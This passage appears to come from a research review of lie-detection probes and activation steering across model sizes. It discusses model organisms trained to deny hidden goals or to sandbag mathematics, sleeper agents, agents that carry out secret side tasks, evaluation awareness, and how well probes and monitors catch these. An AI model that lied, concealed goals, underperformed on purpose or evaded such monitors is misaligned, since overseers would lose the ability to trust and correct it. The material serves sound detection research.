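The researchers also needed evidence that the organisms believed what they denied. They removed every reply in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Then they tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translations whose grammar depends on the user's gender. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% with Qwen 3.6 27B. On 94% of new questions, including one disguised as a puzzle from a hedge-fund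 interview, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

On these organisms every detector except the judge did much worse:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lying | Median balanced accuracy, trained lying | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

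The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.75, so the Did-You-Lie probe's higher balanced accuracy probably reflects a better-placed threshold. The judge reached 0.82, but the researchers' method of verifying beliefs favoured it, because they looked mainly for beliefs that showed in the written reasoning, which the judge reads. A model that kept its belief out of its reasoning too would have failed the check. Cooney and colleagues note that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying already requires some way of detecting the lie.

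The drop could come from the training or from the type of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt of the gender organisms, without any further training. The Apollo probe still scored 0.50, so it fails on this behaviour with or without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training does seem to be the cause of its drop. Perhaps training a model to deny a belief changes what happens inside it when it is asked whether it lied.

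Trained misbehaviour can be easy to detect. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as by writing code with security holes. A direction derived from a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired with the answers yes and no, predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. In those models, a prominent linear feature represented whether a prompt would trigger the misbehaviour. Anthropic left open whether deception that arose without deliberate training would be as easy to detect.

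Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) had already found that detectors performed near chance in many settings of *Liars' Bench*, a collection of prompted and trained lies from open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as detectors failing especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. But some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the question is framed as part of something harmful. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check Llama 3.3 70B's answers in that setting, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels marking a lie and 13% of those marking honesty.

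The 13 model organisms show that trained lying is harder to detect, but they all have 27 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the difficulty grows with size. Later, probes that read several layers did well on these organisms. Researchers separately disagree about whether such organisms resemble models that learn to deceive on their own.

### A poor result on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Before this sweep, the main evidence on a leading company's model came from *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which found that probes like Apollo's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, asking a model whether its own reply was a lie gave an AUROC of 0.82, the best method gave 0.88, and truth probes did worse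 than either prompting or fine-tuning.

A single result on Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot establish that probes stop working on more capable models. Claude 3.5 Haiku differs from Llama 3.3 70B in training data, architecture and safety training as well as capability, and Anthropic has not published its size. The open-model results show that comparing only two models can be misleading. The Apollo probe scored 0.84 on both Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.6, although their capability scores are 14 and 54. It scored 0.72 on MiniMax M2 and 0.95 on Gemma 4 31B, although their capability scores are similar, at 36 and 39. Testing only MiniMax M2 could have suggested that the method fails on capable models.

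The type of lie may also explain the result. Wang and colleagues worked with 32 model organisms, and the Apollo probe also failed on Qwen organisms. The Haiku result still shows that a probe that works on Llama 3.3 70B may not work on another company's model. Attributing the probe's failure on Haiku to capability would require testing it on the same lies in several Claude models.

### Different lies, different probes

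Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one probe could detect every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different system prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of layer only 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%, so the prompt mattered about as much in a model about eight times larger.

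They then wrote prompts for particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or dishonesty under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard Apollo prompt gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 on the 9B model, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. Still, the standard probe scored only 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. A probe based on pressure scored 0.697 on the same set.

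The activations did contain the necessary information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A low score from a general-purpose probe can therefore mean that its training examples were unsuited to the task, even when the model represents the difference clearly. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports a similar weakness in a lie-detection contest, where each of the five linear probes tested gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

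Training the whole model does not solve this problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to say whether a reply was a lie. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, barely better than asking a model without this training. Scale helped more, as Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple question and no extra training. But this tested what a model reports when asked, which may improve with size even if a linear probe on its activations does not.

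### Role-play and obedience

A model playing a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round. Whether this is a lie depends on whether it is judged by the character's beliefs or the ordinary assistant's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the assistant's, because a false answer can mislead the user whichever character gives it. They collected 8,916 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, some given as an ordinary assistant and others as one of 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation.

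Most of the existing probes did well at first on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting which prompt was used. To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt. The AUROC of the Apollo probe then fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and that of the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.90 to 0.33, which means both tended to give true answers higher lie scores than false ones.

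Obedience may be part of the reason. In another test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. One answer, "(13)", was correct but broke the formatting rule, and the other, "[11]", was wrong but followed it. On such items, every existing probe but one scored below chance. The exception scored well only because its ratings were reversed, and on several other tests it rated honest answers as more dishonest than lies. The probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies dishonesty in models trained to be honest. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give the wrong answer, so that obedient answers were not always true. Its AUROC on the Llama model was 0.98 whether or not the prompts differed.

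One could object that a probe for deceptive intent should judge statements by the character's beliefs. A flat-earther who admits that the Earth is round is speaking out of character, and the model would not normally have written that reply. Cooney and colleagues also accept that some role-play prompts may lead a model to adopt the false belief, so that its answer is not a lie by their definition. On that view, the low scores show that these probes measure something other than factual truth, which could still be useful to an auditor.

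Either way, the finding makes the 31-model sweep harder to interpret, because its honest and lying replies also followed different system prompts. More capable models might more clearly represent an instruction to lie, and that alone could make a probe's accuracy rise with capability. Nobody has repeated the sweep with true and false answers under the same prompt. The three models that von Klinski and colleagues tested show no sign that probes would work better on more capable models. Under a shared prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC was 0.33 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.17 on the more capable Gemma 4 31B.

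## Larger probes on the biggest open models

Single-layer probes did poorly on models trained to lie, and Cooney and colleagues proposed reading several layers at once as one possible remedy. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI tested multi-layer probes on models as large as Kimi K3.

Their target is the "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent or whether the statement is actually true. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia states a knowing falsehood if it answers "Canberra". The researchers accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation itself establishes the fact, the model gives a different answer once they remove some pressure, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

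Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone reveals it, as when an agent reads a report that a test failed and then tells the user it passed. They call other falsehoods, such as a denial of a hidden goal, introspective because labelling them takes outside knowledge of the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same labelled transcript can be used for every model, so the researchers trained their probes almost entirely on these and tested whether the probes also worked on introspective ones.

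### The FIBS dataset

The training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood. About three quarters extend existing datasets with a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?" Both the earlier answer and the reply to the follow-up may be honest or dishonest. For example, the reply "Yes, I was being straight with you" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one. In 39,250 transcripts the final reply is stock text like this, so a probe has to use the context to classify it.

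Von Klinski and colleagues found that earlier probes could score well by detecting an instruction to lie. The design of FIBS also guards against this shortcut. One part of it includes both honest and dishonest answers after instructions to lie, and both after instructions to be truthful.

Fewer than half of the 455,899 candidate transcripts passed a filter that required four AI judges to agree with the label. A stronger judge, Claude Fable 5, then disagreed with an estimated 0.74% of the remaining labels. The main weakness of FIBS is that the probed models wrote almost none of it, so the probes mostly learned from a model's activations as it processed another model's falsehoods. Versions of Gemma 3 27B wrote 47% of the final replies.

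### Four probe designs

All four probes take activations from the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- The linear ensemble is six ordinary linear probes, one per layer, whose outputs the researchers average. It reads only the last token. On Kimi K3 it has about 43,000 trainable numbers.
- The MLP ensemble reads the same token but replaces each linear probe with a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries. It has 11 million trainable numbers.
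- The EFC (early-fusion covariance) probe joins the six activations at each token into one vector and compresses it to 64 numbers. It then classifies using their average over the last question and reply, and how they vary together from token to token. It has 5.5 million.
- The axial probe is a small transformer with four blocks. Each block combines information across the tokens of the last question and reply, then across the six layers. It has 8.1 million.

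The researchers usually score a transcript x by adding a follow-up question and supplying both possible answers themselves. If f is the probe's output, the score is

c(x) = f(x, false answer if the model lied) − f(x, true answer if the model lied)

Suppose the question is "Did you respond truthfully?" If the model lied, "Yes" is the false answer, and the probe might give 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", a difference of 0.7. If the model was honest, the probe might give 0.3 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No", a difference of −0.5. Anything else in the conversation that raises both outputs equally leaves the difference unchanged.

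### From 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

To compare models of different sizes, Hollinsworth and colleagues used nine models: five from the Qwen3.5 family, three from NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family, and Kimi K3. Each worked as an agent on tasks from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena. In half of the runs, the system prompt also told the agent to carry out a second task in secret. After every action, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the two answers. The probes had to distinguish actions taken after the agent began the secret task from all other actions.

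Every probe did far worse on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on the larger ones in each family. On the largest models, most probes had AUROCs above 0.90. The table gives a stricter measure, the share of secret-task actions that the best of the four probes caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of the other actions.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Best probe | Share caught |
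|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 2 | EFC | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 9 | EFC | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | EFC | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 | 10 | Axial | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 17 | EFC | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30 | 3 | MLP ensemble | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120 | 12 | Axial | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | Linear ensemble | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | EFC | 64.5% |

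Among the Qwen models, detection improves steeply up to 27 billion parameters but not beyond, much as it did with simple probes on prompted lies. The gap between model families is also larger than any effect of size above 27 billion parameters, since the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron scores no better than a 9-billion-parameter Qwen.

The probes scored low on Qwen3.5-2B partly because the model is a weak agent. It completed none of the main tasks and began the secret task in only 66 of 206 runs. It may also not have understood the follow-up question well, since rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on this model but by at most 0.06 on the larger Qwens. However, the probes were also weak on it in a simpler test, described below, that had no agent task.

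### The gap on Kimi K3

On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. But on Kimi K3, the linear ensemble scored 0.89 and the MLP ensemble 0.94, while the EFC and axial probes both scored 0.98. The gap was much larger at the 1% threshold, where the linear ensemble caught 16.4% of secret-task actions and the EFC probe caught 64.5%.

Even 0.89 may overstate the linear ensemble's performance. The instruction to pursue the secret task stays in the model's context while the probe runs, so a probe could raise its score just by detecting the instruction. About 71% of the other actions on Kimi K3 came from runs without that instruction, and the remaining 29% came from runs with it, before the agent had started on the secret task. A detector that recognised only the instruction would score secret-task actions above all of the 71% and level with the 29%, for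 an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.85. The linear ensemble is only slightly above that. The wider-reading probes must be detecting something about the actions themselves.

On Kimi K3, linear probes transferred less well from FIBS to the agent task, but they still worked on held-out FIBS transcripts. The single-layer linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.923 there, compared with 0.925 on Qwen3.5-397B. Testing only linear probes could suggest that the signal fades in the largest models, though the sweep does not support that as a general rule. On Nemotron-3 Ultra the order was reversed, with the linear ensemble catching 45.6% and the EFC and axial probes under 30%.

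Kimi K3 keeps its earlier written reasoning in context, while the other models drop it by default. Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation by keeping the reasoning for the Nemotron models too, where the EFC and axial probes still had no advantage. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is Kimi K3's attention residuals. These let later layers draw selectively on earlier ones, so a probe of one layer might miss part of the signal.

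The comparison also changes several things at once. The MLP ensemble reads the same token as the linear one, so its higher score suggests that curved boundaries help. But the researchers chose its training settings on a Qwen model, and those settings were not the best ones for Kimi K3. The EFC and axial probes read more tokens and combine layers before classifying. A linear probe that read all six layers and many tokens together might close much of the gap, but the study did not include one. So far, Kimi K3 is a single case in which a linear probe weakened but still worked, and a more complex probe recovered most of the loss.

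### Lies that the text does not reveal

A careful reader can often see from an agent's transcript that it is carrying out the secret task. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore ran three tests in which the visible text is not enough to tell whether the model is lying.

One experiment used multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered with the same letter in all ten tries. The researchers then added a hint, supposedly from an answer key. If the hint was wrong and the model followed it without mentioning it in its answer, they asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" The axial probe had a near-perfect AUROC on Qwen models from Qwen3.5-9B upwards. The EFC and axial probes consistently beat the two ensembles, and all the probes were weakest on Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the models with the fewest active parameters.

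Another test used 90 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, on which Chinese models sometimes repeat the government's line. All four probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model tested except Qwen3.5-2B, where they scored 0.61 to 0.80. This includes Kimi K3, so its linear ensemble is not weak on every kind of falsehood. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated as extremely deceptive or fully truthful and discarded the other 81% to 92%. For some models, the truthful answers also came from as few as two questions, so the probes may have separated the answers partly by topic.

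The hidden-goal test comes closest to what an auditor would need. It used seven of the Qwen 3.6 27B models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to deny a hidden behavior, plus a new one that secretly promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs. The researchers questioned each model about its own goal and about goals that only the others had, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. They removed the written reasoning before running the probes, then asked whether the model had responded truthfully.

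| Hidden behavior | Linear ensemble | Axial probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Overpraises Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
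| Fails at mathematics in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. Its median across all eight was 0.91, only slightly better than the simpler linear ensemble's 0.90.

The self-report column uses no probe. It compares the probabilities that the organism gives to admitting and denying that it was untruthful, and its median was also 0.91. This method can rank lies above honest answers even if the organism always denies its goal, as long as it gives the admission a slightly higher probability when it lies than when it answers honestly. A probe might still be useful if a model learned to control those probabilities, but none of these organisms had been under pressure to do so. On the agent task, the best probe caught more than self-report on each of the three largest models.

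The Bird Labs organism pursues its hidden goal only when a line in the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the axial probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials that it had such a goal, at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers. When the line marked the user as a free customer, the probe flagged 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the organism "believes" it has no hidden goal in that setting. If so, an auditor who probed a model only in contexts where it doesn't pursue its hidden goal would miss the goal.

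The mathematics organism might not believe its denials are lies either. The probe's AUROC on this organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the preceding turn contained one of the organism's own deliberately wrong answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe works once the organism is aware of its behavior. However, the wrong answer also puts a visible falsehood in the conversation, which is what probes trained on FIBS are meant to detect. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found deliberate underperformance nearly impossible to detect with models fine-tuned on other kinds of lie. FIBS does include thousands of deliberately wrong exam answers, but training on them was not enough to solve the problem.

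### Why the earlier probes did worse

Cooney and colleagues reported near-chance results on largely the same organisms, but they measured balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, and much of the apparent contradiction comes from that choice of measure. The Did-You-Lie probe's median AUROC was 0.75. In the closest comparison available to Hollinsworth and colleagues, on the seven shared organism types, the axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, which leaves a gap of 0.19 to explain.

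Both teams trained a separate set of probes for each organism and kept only lies in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so these two choices cannot explain much of the difference between their results.

Probe design explains part of the gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across four layers. By their estimate, switching from the best of these probes to the axial probe accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. Switching from the worst would account for all of it. They also checked whether their new questions were easier than those released with the organisms, and the medians were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

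They did not separate the remaining differences. FIBS is far more varied than the questions about cities that trained the Did-You-Lie probe. The honest answers used for comparison differed, and Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms built on two Qwen models instead of one. The axial probe also read each denial with the written reasoning still in context. That reasoning states the hidden goal, which probably made the task easier.

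More training data may not explain the rest. On the agent task, increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC by 0.01 or less in ten of twelve combinations of probe and model. The exceptions were the MLP ensemble and the axial probe on Kimi K3, which gained 0.175 and 0.026. Hopkins and colleagues found that most of the improvement in fine-tuned detectors came within the first 400 examples, and that adding more kinds of lies to the training data did not help them detect unfamiliar kinds. Neither team measured how the amount of training data affects detection of hidden goals.

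The improvement also looks smaller at a strict threshold. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of lies across the seven shared organisms while flagging at most 2% of honest answers. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two thresholds are not fully comparable, and a looser one would raise the axial probe's figure, but an auditor who could tolerate few false alarms would still miss most of these lies.

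## Steering vectors in small and large models

Steering is a stricter test than probing, because adding a vector changes the output only if later layers respond to it. Some researchers have found larger models harder to steer, others have found them easier, and the most carefully controlled comparison across model sizes showed no clear trend. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers set the vector's strength and measured its effect.

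### Choosing and measuring strength

Suppose a steering vector of length 8 is added to the activations of two models, one with activations of length 20 and the other with activations of length 200. The vector is 40% as long as the first model's activations but only 4% as long as the second's. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the first model's activation by about 22 degrees and the second's by about 2. A researcher who used the same vector length in both would conclude that the second model resists steering, although the vector was only a tenth as long relative to that model's activations. The second model would need a vector of length 80 to match the first.

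Steering vectors also vary in length. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The unscaled difference-in-means vector was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, and this ratio did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Wu and colleagues therefore set steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, much as Armstrong and colleagues did.

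Equal fractions can still have different effects, because models differ in sensitivity. McKenzie and colleagues instead matched models by the effect itself, adjusting each vector until the steered model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. This lets researchers compare how equally disrupted models behave, but it removes from the comparison any difference in how hard the models are to disrupt.

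Steering can become less effective as its strength increases. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 7B, stronger steering brought out the target concept but eventually made the output less fluent and less faithful to instructions, so moderate strengths gave the best overall results. Wu and colleagues found that even the effect on the target rose, peaked and then fell as strength increased. The same strength may be near the peak for one model and well past it for another.

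A large steering vector can also have the intended effect without representing the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for a task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the task vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the others had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. Without these controls, the Qwen result would have looked like evidence for a task direction.

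The apparent strength of a steering vector also depends on whether its effect is measured in odds or in percentage points. Suppose a vector multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.7. A model that refuses half the time will then refuse 73% of the time, a gain of 23 points, but a model that already refuses 95% of the time will gain only 3. If larger models start out more certain of their answers, the same change in odds will look weaker in percentage points.

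### Sweeps that point in different directions

The main evidence that steering weakens with size comes from refusal in Llama 2. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions, such as a request for help with stealing money followed by one answer that refuses and one that complies. They added a refusal vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded the largest change in the probability of the matching answer. With x as the number of parameters in billions, they fitted the peak effect y with

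y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so more than 90% of the drop is between 7B and 13B. But the curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit these three points exactly, which leaves no data to check its shape. Below about 2 billion parameters, it also predicts a change in probability greater than 1, which is impossible.

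In the Pythia models, Billa found growth instead. The count of steerable concepts, which rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, is not a direct measure of steering, though. A concept counts as steerable if the model's output layer, applied directly to the activations of some earlier layer, picks the right word on more than 10% of prompts. The measured effect of steering was the average rise in the target word's probability:

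| Pythia model | Steerable concepts, out of 23 | Mean rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 | 0.037 |

The mean effect is about 3.4 times larger in the biggest model than in the smallest. But the 410-million-parameter model already matches the biggest, so the whole increase could be due to a weakness of the smallest model.

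*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers steered both models towards replies that were toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful to a source text, then combined scores for steering success, coherence and variety of wording. Across 16 pairings of one of these faults with a steering method, the smaller model did significantly better in eight and the larger in two. But the researchers used the same ten steering strengths for both models, without adjusting for the length of their activations. They also added a vector at every layer, so the larger model, which has more layers, received more vectors.

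Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, also steered at every layer, but they set the strength separately for each model and concept. They trained a nonlinear classifier on each layer and used the direction to which its output was most sensitive as the steering vector. The team later observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego, where two of them work. The quote does not separate the effect of size from that of newer training. Deshpande and colleagues included the same kind of vector among their four methods, so how the vectors were found probably does not explain why the two teams disagree.

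The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal experiment in which steering failed on larger models. Its author used Claude to test whether Gemma 3 models could be steered into calling a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about caracaras. As the strength increased, the author tracked how often each model called the bird an owl and how many of five simple coding problems it could still solve. Smaller models could give the wrong answer while still coding adequately, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of usable strengths again narrowed with size.

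### A sweep with matched strengths

Wu and colleagues designed their sweep to remove several of these problems. They steered Qwen3 models towards 24 concepts, including Paris, Einstein and freedom, and paired each concept with another, such as Paris with Tokyo. They measured the effect of steering as the change in the log of the ratio between the probabilities of words for the two concepts. An effect of 7 multiplies that ratio by about 1,100. They used some of the concepts to choose the layer and relative strength, and measured the effect on the rest.

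Steering had seemed to improve steadily with model size in tests with raw vectors at a fixed setting. With the controls in place, the effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling in size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). From the smallest model to the largest, that interval is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 3.3, compared with an average effect of 12. The interval accounts only for variation among concepts, not for differences among the five models' separate training runs. The models' effects range from 6.9 to 17.2 and don't consistently rise or fall with size.

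Wu and colleagues also tested larger models and other families, with a coarser search for the best setting above 14 billion parameters:

| Family | Sizes in the fine search (billions) | Effects | Size in the coarse search (billions) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2, 13.1 | 32 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 11.0, 13.1, 11.0 | 70 | 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7.0 | 24 | 5.5 |
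| Gemma 2 | 9 | 21.0 | 27 | 22.9 |

Steering still worked in every large model, but in three of the four families the largest model had the weakest effect. The drop coincides with the switch to a coarser search, which tried 6 settings instead of 15 and could have missed better ones. That search did include the layer that worked best in all five smaller Qwen3 models, so the decline could also be real. Wu and colleagues draw no conclusion about a trend at these sizes.

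### Differences between models, behaviours and prompts

Model size explains little of the variation in results in a much broader replication. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods, none of them ordinary difference-in-means steering, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and about 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the activations on a prompt without any. A task vector is an activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at one layer on a prompt without them.

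Da Silva and colleagues measured how often function vectors and task vectors reached at least 90% of the accuracy a model achieved with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors did so in 20% of model-task pairs at the default settings and in 52% after an extensive search. Task vectors did so in 35%. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but the results for function vectors showed almost no pattern across model sizes.

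The third method, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It had improved the truthfulness of the original Llama models, but it made little difference on most newer models and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B on TruthfulQA from 44% to 39%. Tests on different sizes of model from a single family could easily have missed failures like these.

How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and had another model score the replies out of 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a simple prompt 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate someone. Steering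 also lowered the average relevance of replies to 44, compared with about 80 for prompting.

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on individual prompts. For example, a vector that raises the probability of a behaviour by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest has a mean effect of 0.15. Tan and colleagues (2024) found many cases in which steering produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. For some behaviours, no layer or strength worked. Bas and Novak discuss these results, as do Deshpande and colleagues.

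Researchers have looked for geometric properties that predict such failures. A difference-in-means vector averages the differences between pairs of contrasting examples. In Llama 2 7B, Braun found steering more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions and when the two classes of activations were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. Their result may differ because they compared the averages of the two classes without accounting for the scatter around them. Neither study varied model size, so it is unknown whether these predictors become more or less accurate with scale.

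### Steering against prompting

In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark run on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting beat every steering method tested. Prompting still had an advantage in October 2026, when *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods on two models. Some activation methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks, but none had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects.

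Prompting is a poor substitute for steering in some uses. Deshpande and colleagues used both methods to generate examples of bad replies for training safety classifiers. For three of the four kinds of fault, the best steered examples produced a better classifier than prompted ones did. But steering needed careful tuning, as only 41 of 136 steering set-ups beat prompting. Prompting is also unsuitable when researchers want to change a model's behaviour without leaving evidence of the change in its input.

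### Recovery in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues found the main evidence that models recover from steering, a gap in successful restarts between Llama 3.3 70B, at 3.8% of replies, and four smaller Llama and Gemma 2 models. They asked the models 38 "explain how" questions while adding a vector for an unrelated topic at every token. In one example, the 70B model was asked to explain probability while a vector for body positions was added. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly correct explanation, with a stray reference to optical refraction.

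Because the researchers matched first attempts by score, weaker steering of the large model is unlikely to explain the gap. Steering triggered the restarts, since none occurred in 7,892 replies without it. But the vector was added 41% of the way through the 70B model's layers, compared with about 60% in three of the smaller models, so its position may also contribute to the gap. The count also includes only restarts that the model announced in words, so a smaller model that returned to the topic without saying so would not have been counted.

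When McKenzie and colleagues told the 70B model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting, its rate of successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction had more effect in larger models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

Off-topic text can trigger a restart, but that does not fully explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. With the vector still active, continuations scored 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it started from an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when it started from its own corrected text. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may occur because the corrected text is a stronger cue or because the model counteracts the vector internally.

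### The argument that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes a forecast from such results. Steering has to be strong enough that the model does not recover from it, but weak enough that the model stays competent. If more capable models recover better, the range between these limits will shrink to nothing. The author is most concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers can try to steer a model into treating a test as real, which resembles making it accept a false fact. Evaluation awareness went from an isolated observation in 2024 to a serious obstacle for testers by early 2026, and the author thinks resistance to steering could develop as quickly.

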